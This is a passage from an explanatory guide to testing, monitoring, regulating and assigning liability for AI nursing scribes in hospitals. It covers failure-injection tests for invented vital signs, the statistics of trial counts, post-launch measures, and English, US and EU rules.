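> Blood pressure at 09:12 was 98/54, but this is not confirmed. The pulse was not recorded. Pain is 6 out of 10, but the side is not confirmed. Please measure blood pressure and pulse, and ask where the pain is.

If nobody responds by 09:35, the system contacts the responsible doctor through the hospital's usual procedure for a patient who may be getting worse. Low blood pressure with a fast pulse can mean that the patient is bleeding, so the missing pulse makes the low reading more worrying.

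The other two questions can wait longer. If the penicillin question is still open at 10:15, it goes to the nurse in charge, who can ask the patient or send a colleague. If the answer is "yes", it goes to the ward pharmacist. If the nurse answers that nobody has inspected the wound, the inspection becomes that nurse's task, due by 18:30. If it has not been done by then, the nurse in charge has half an hour to find someone to do it before the night shift arrives.

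These times are illustrations, and a hospital should set its own with the nurses who will receive the messages.

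## Testing the fallbacks, monitoring them and meeting the rules

Before launch, a hospital can test whether escalation messages arrive and whether the software leaves the pulse field blank when it should. It can do this by causing each failure on purpose in a copy of the record system with fictional patients.

### Forcing each failure

The table gives such a test for the invented case. Nobody seems to have published one for nursing scribes, so the pass marks are suggestions.

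| Failure | How to cause it | Expected behaviour | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated reply | Lower the output limit so that the draft stops after "pain 6 out of 10" | The system discards the unfinished text, processes the dictation in shorter pieces and tells the nurse if entries are still missing | No unfinished text delivered in 300 trials |
| Inaudible value | Play an alarm over the pulse | The pulse stays blank with "Pulse not heard", and the nurse can still confirm the blood pressure | No invented pulse in 300 trials |
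| Planted conflict | Enter "no known allergies" in the chart and mention a penicillin rash in the recording | The nurse sees both statements and one question, and the software changes neither | No silent change in 300 trials |
| Disabled checker | Switch off the judge model | The system holds back the wound description, delivers the blood pressure and reports that a check did not run | Every trial |
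| Full outage | Cut the connection halfway through the dictation | The screen tells the nurse to chart by hand, and the system files nothing from the backlog without confirmation | Every trial |
| Unanswered question | Leave the nurse's handset untouched | The nurse in charge gets the request at 09:25 and the doctor hears at 09:35 | Every trial |

Testers can simulate refusals and empty replies by temporarily replacing the language model with a small program that returns them on demand.

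Ordinary software controls the outage warning and the escalation times. It mostly behaves the same way under the same conditions, so a few dozen trials on different wards, devices and shifts should expose most of its faults. The first three tests need many more trials because a language model might leave the pulse blank 50 times and invent one on the 51st.

The outage test should involve the ward's own staff, at least once at night, because it also tests whether they can find the paper forms. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is examining how well staff prepare for losing their record systems. It expects to have findings in spring 2027, according to its *Electronic patient record systems*.

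A system that left every field blank would pass the inaudible-value test. The hospital should therefore include ordinary dictations in the test and limit the share of clearly spoken values the system may leave blank, perhaps to 5%.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A hospital that sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials gives a quick approximation of this 95% upper limit.

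| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A demonstration with 30 clean dictations proves very little. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. If alarms drown out 40 pulse readings a day across a hospital, a nurse would see an invented pulse every two or three days at that rate.

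The 300-trial test can also reject good systems. A system that invents a pulse in only 0.1% of trials would fail it about a quarter of the time. A test that allows one failure in 473 trials gives the same 95% confidence, and that system would pass it 92% of the time.

The hospital has to choose the number of trials in advance. If a vendor could repeat the 300-trial test until a run had no failures, a system with a 1% failure rate would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. After a fix, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier trials tested different software.

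The trials must also differ from one another. Playing one recording 300 times mainly tests that recording. Suppose ten nurses record 30 dictations each, and results from the same nurse have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.9, so the 300 trials count as about 77 independent ones. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is still about 4%. With 60 nurses recording five dictations each, the limit would be about 1.4%.

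### What to measure after launch

Real wards will produce failures that nobody thought to plant. Five measures cover most of what a hospital needs to know about its fallbacks.

| Measure | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback rate | Share of attempted entries that the system did not deliver as drafted | System log |
| Unneeded fallbacks | Share of fallbacks in which the withheld entry was correct | Reviewer with the recording |
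| Bad drafts delivered silently | Share of delivered entries that were wrong and carried no warning | Reviewer with the recording |
| Blanks left at signature | Share of blanks still unfilled when the nurse signs | System log |
| Time to resolve | Time from the first alert to an answer, as a median and for the slowest tenth | System log |

The log supplies three of these almost for free, which makes it tempting to stop there. But a falling fallback rate can mean that the system has become more dangerous. Suppose a ward dictates 10,000 entries a week, and a model update makes the model's guesses more plausible, so that the checks catch fewer of them:

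| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries in the drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong entries withheld | 800 | 400 |
| Correct entries withheld | 200 | 100 |
| Fallback rate | 10% | 5% |
| Unneeded share of fallbacks | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong entries delivered silently | 200 | 600 |
| Wrong share of delivered entries | 2.2% | 6.3% |

The nurses are interrupted half as often and will probably be pleased. Reviewing the withheld entries would not reveal the problem either, since a fifth of them were correct both before and after the update. A reviewer who checked 300 randomly chosen delivered entries against the recordings would expect to find about 7 errors before the update and about 19 after.

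The rate can also fall because the drafts have improved, because nurses have stopped using the scribe in noisy rooms, or because a checker has crashed and the system is failing open. Splitting the rate by field, ward, reason and model version helps distinguish these causes. A low number of blanks at signature is also ambiguous, because nurses may be typing likely values to clear the screen.

### Comparing drafts with signed notes

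Edit counts do not measure how carefully people review drafts, so a hospital needs the recording, the raw draft and the signed version for each sampled entry.

A common shortcut is to score word overlap. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* scored 919 messages by 100 physicians at a large hospital using ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1, which measure how many single words two texts share. Physicians chose the draft for 58% of replies. When they kept much of it, the ROUGE-1 similarity was 86%, compared with 16% when they started from a blank reply. Like edit distance, these scores indicate whether staff use the drafts but not whether the signed text is safe.

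With the recording, a reviewer can classify each entry as right or wrong before and after review. Suppose 1,000 sampled entries divide like this:

- 940 are correct in both the draft and the signed note.
- 30 are wrong in the draft and correct in the signed note.
- 25 are wrong in both.
- 5 are correct in the draft and wrong in the signed note.

The nurses caught 30 of 55 errors (55%) and added five of their own.

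*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a physician review of 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a model commented on clinicians' notes. Although clinicians left their documentation unchanged in 62% of encounters, harmful advice appeared in the final documentation in 67 (58%) of the 115 encounters where the model made actively harmful recommendations. In 118 encounters, the tool removed all the risk present in the clinician's first note. The tool gave advice rather than drafting notes, so these percentages don't carry over to scribes.

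Reviewers have to check notes before the recordings are deleted. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a Hawaiian pilot in which the vendor deleted audio and transcripts after 30 days. Quarterly auditors there would have had nothing to compare the older notes with. A hospital whose scribe stores no audio needs consent to record a small sample, or an observer at the bedside.

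### Relying on staff to report errors

Asking staff to rate drafts takes much less work than auditing them, but the share of drafts they rate tends to fall. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a university hospital in Brussels that summarised records, answered questions and drafted notes. Users could rate any answer with a few clicks. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of 815 eligible answers (5.8%). After the hospital opened the assistant to all physicians, nurses and students, 1,028 people used it over five months in 2025. They sent 20,225 messages and left 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of answers.

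Griot and colleagues think the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and knew that others were watching. They also point to time pressure and the extra clicks. The ratings they did receive were hard to interpret. One physician gave a thumbs-up while commenting that the assistant had failed to copy a surgical protocol correctly. The 73 pilot conversations about writing notes received no feedback, which could mean that the notes were good or that nobody bothered to give any.

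A hospital can't conclude from a fall in complaints that its scribe is safe. Suppose the scribe produces 1,000 drafts a day and 20 have a serious error. If clinicians notice half of those errors and report 1% of the ones they notice, the hospital gets one report every ten days on average. If the number of errors doubled, it would get one every five days, and it could take months to distinguish the increase from chance. Griot and colleagues suggest reviewing a systematic sample of conversations and having a second model search for unsafe answers. The sample matters more, because the second model may miss the same errors as the first.

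The Hawaiian pilot had a similar gap. It produced more than 25,600 notes, but the researchers judged safety from clinicians' own ratings of only 494, or about 2%. Clinicians gave 23 of these one of the two lowest scores for accuracy. Unless the 494 notes were a random sample, we can't use their ratings to estimate how many of the other notes were as inaccurate.

National reporting has produced even less. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report problems. The scheme received only five reports about scribes in the 12 months to May 2026, according to HSJ (2026), a health service trade journal. They concerned incorrect information, failures to save files and patient consent. HSJ also found that only three of 23 registered suppliers were listed on the reporting website. The MHRA added the other 20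 after HSJ asked about them, so missing names can no longer explain a lack of reports.

HSSIB has begun a separate investigation into hospital scribes and expects to report in summer 2027. Its *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* warns that routes for reporting AI incidents are not yet mature enough to give confidence that anyone is spotting new risks.

### Errors that patients found

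Patients sometimes notice errors that clinicians miss. Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, began its research after people complained to local branches about errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people chose to send in.

In several stories, the patient noticed an error that the professional had missed. One patient, who also worked in health care, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it but described it as a typo.

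*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more of the cases. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was left with a diagnosis that the test had ruled out. Another scribe recorded advice to continue Prozac, though the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. A third left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

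Searching the transcript for drug names should catch the Prozac error. The automated checks are poor at detecting omissions such as the missing prescription. Every hospital's test set should include the lost "null", along with cases where "no", "denies" or "without" is dropped, because losing one of these words reverses the finding and the sentence still reads well.

The stories can't show how common such errors are, and Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make records more or less accurate. The poll is better evidence of what the public wants. In it, 69% of respondents would feel more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the draft, and 81% wanted staff to tell them about the scribe and ask for consent. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had an appointment in the past year were unaware of any scribe, although many of their clinicians may not have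 used one.

Patients can report errors only if they know that a scribe wrote the text and whom to contact. Healthwatch England recommends telling them both. Hospitals should count patients' corrections alongside those from staff. Patients who read their records online are not typical of everyone on a ward, so their corrections can supplement the random sample but cannot replace it.

### The rules in England

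Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026), a scribe is a medical device only if its intended purpose is medical, which the regulator judges from the manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising. Software that only transcribes or summarises a conversation for a clinician to review is not a device, but it becomes one if the manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

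According to the MHRA's examples, a product can turn a conversation into structured entries and remind the clinician about missing data without counting as a medical device, as long as the clinician confirms the result. The prompt "Wound not mentioned. Did you inspect it?" seems to fit that description. It is less clear whether an automatic alert to a doctor about a blood pressure of 98/54 would make the product a device, because the legal definition includes monitoring disease and none of the nine examples covers such an alert. The hospital should ask the supplier or the MHRA before turning on the alert.

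One example that counts as a medical device both saves transcripts without review and orders tests by itself, so it doesn't show whether saving without review would be enough to make a scribe a device. The MHRA exempts a summarising scribe whose drafts a clinician reviews before they enter the record. But a scribe that filed drafts automatically if no clinician responded by a deadline would no longer match that description.

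The MHRA expects manufacturers of medical devices to reduce known hazards, such as hallucination, through design before they rely on warnings. These manufacturers must also report serious incidents. For products that are not medical devices, the MHRA refers users to the health service's guidance.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies two clinical safety standards whether or not the product is a medical device. DCB0129 requires the supplier to document the product's safety. DCB0160 requires the organisation that deploys it to write a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to use) and keep a hazard log. The guidance lists risks such as wrong or late output, lost data and an unavailable system. Each row of the failure test could become an entry in the hazard log, with the result as evidence.

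The guidance requires users to approve every output before anyone acts on it. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* also requires them to approve the text before it enters the record and makes them responsible for keeping the record correct. Staff report safety concerns through their local system, which feeds the national Learn from Patient Safety Events database. They report concerns about devices through Yellow Card.

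The buyer has to decide most of the details. NHS England tells hospitals to define their own targets for accuracy and uptime, to give clinicians a simple way to correct errors, and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Its example of an uptime target is 99.9%, which permits almost nine hours of outage a year, and those hours could all fall in one night. A pilot may last up to four months and does not exempt anyone from the rules.

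NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 suppliers, but it offers limited reassurance because they certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their evidence is complete. The local organisation remains responsible for all assurance.

NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter to hospital leaders, makes boards responsible for clear incident reporting and continuing monitoring. Under the letter, contracts should also let the hospital address new risks whenever the supplier updates its AI model. The hospital could use that right to repeat the 300-trial tests before each update reaches a ward.

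Doctors' groups think these arrangements place too much responsibility on individuals. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar products may face different rules depending on how their makers market them. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports criticism that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. The MHRA's approach spares simple transcription tools a costly approval process. But research on review shows that clinicians miss many errors, which supports the critics because the rules for non-device scribes rely heavily on clinicians to catch them.

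The rules may change. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published recommendations in September, and the government has yet to respond. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission wants contracts to state which risks the manufacturer and the provider each control, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden after deployment. The commission also recommends improving the Yellow Card scheme.

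### The rules in the United States and the European Union

US law excludes some software from the definition of a medical device, including software for hospital administration and, under certain conditions, for patient records that health professionals create or review. A scribe that only drafts notes for a clinician to check probably falls outside the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) device rules, which would then not require tests of its fallbacks or human review. If the software is a device, a hospital must notify the manufacturer of any death or serious injury the software may have caused, and must also notify the FDA of any such death. For scribes that are not devices, the hospital has to rely on its own incident system.

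The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. They ask hospitals to monitor the quality of AI tools after installing them, to train staff and to share reports of safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, and each hospital has to choose its own error limits, review procedures and staffing.

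The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Developers must make these systems robust, and the Act lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to do so. Hospitals that use them must monitor them, keep logs for at least six months, report serious incidents and assign trained people to oversee them. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not be high-risk.

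In one doubtful case, the Brussels assistant also suggested diagnoses, so Griot and colleagues registered it with the Belgian regulator as a device built in-house and prepared early for the Act's duties on high-risk systems. They tracked every model version and had experienced users try each update before general release. The Act's duties take effect in stages, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay those for high-risk systems, so buyers should check which dates now apply.

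### Who answers for a signed error

Suppose the nurse in the invented case signs a note with a made-up pulse of 78, a colleague relies on it, and the patient's internal bleeding goes unnoticed for hours. The software can't be liable in English law because it is not a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce confirmed this in a July 2026 statement on harm caused by AI. The statement doesn't bind courts, but judges may well follow it. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

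The patient's claim would most likely be against the hospital. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that hospitals have a "non-delegable" duty to treat patients safely, which they cannot pass to anyone else. The taskforce concludes that a hospital is likely to be liable when AI causes harm that this duty covers, even if the hospital was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used. A hospital can also be liable for an employee's negligent use of the software.

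The nurse remains professionally responsible for the entry. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises clinicians to document why they used an AI tool, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer. That is reasonable when a doctor consults a tool about a diagnosis, but no nurse can write such notes for hundreds of flowsheet entries. So the software should log the draft, the model version, the checks that ran and the nurse's answers. This log would matter a great deal to the nurse if it showed that the system had presented the pulse as checked when the checker was down.

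The hospital could then try to recover its costs from the supplier. Several failures may have contributed to the harm, including the model's fabrication, the missed check and the nurse's review. The taskforce thinks courts could in principle apply an existing rule for such cases, which can hold a party liable if its breach contributed materially to the damage. But NHS England warns that there is little case law and that the hospital may have to pay if the supplier lacks enough insurance or hasn't fully accepted responsibility. It also advises stating in the contract who is responsible for anything the hospital customises, such as note templates. If the hospital wrote the default text that hid the missing pulse, it may be unable to recover its costs from anyone else.

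In the United States, state malpractice law generally governs such claims, and a clinician's signature on a note is strong evidence that the clinician adopted it. An American hospital therefore needs the same logs and contract terms.
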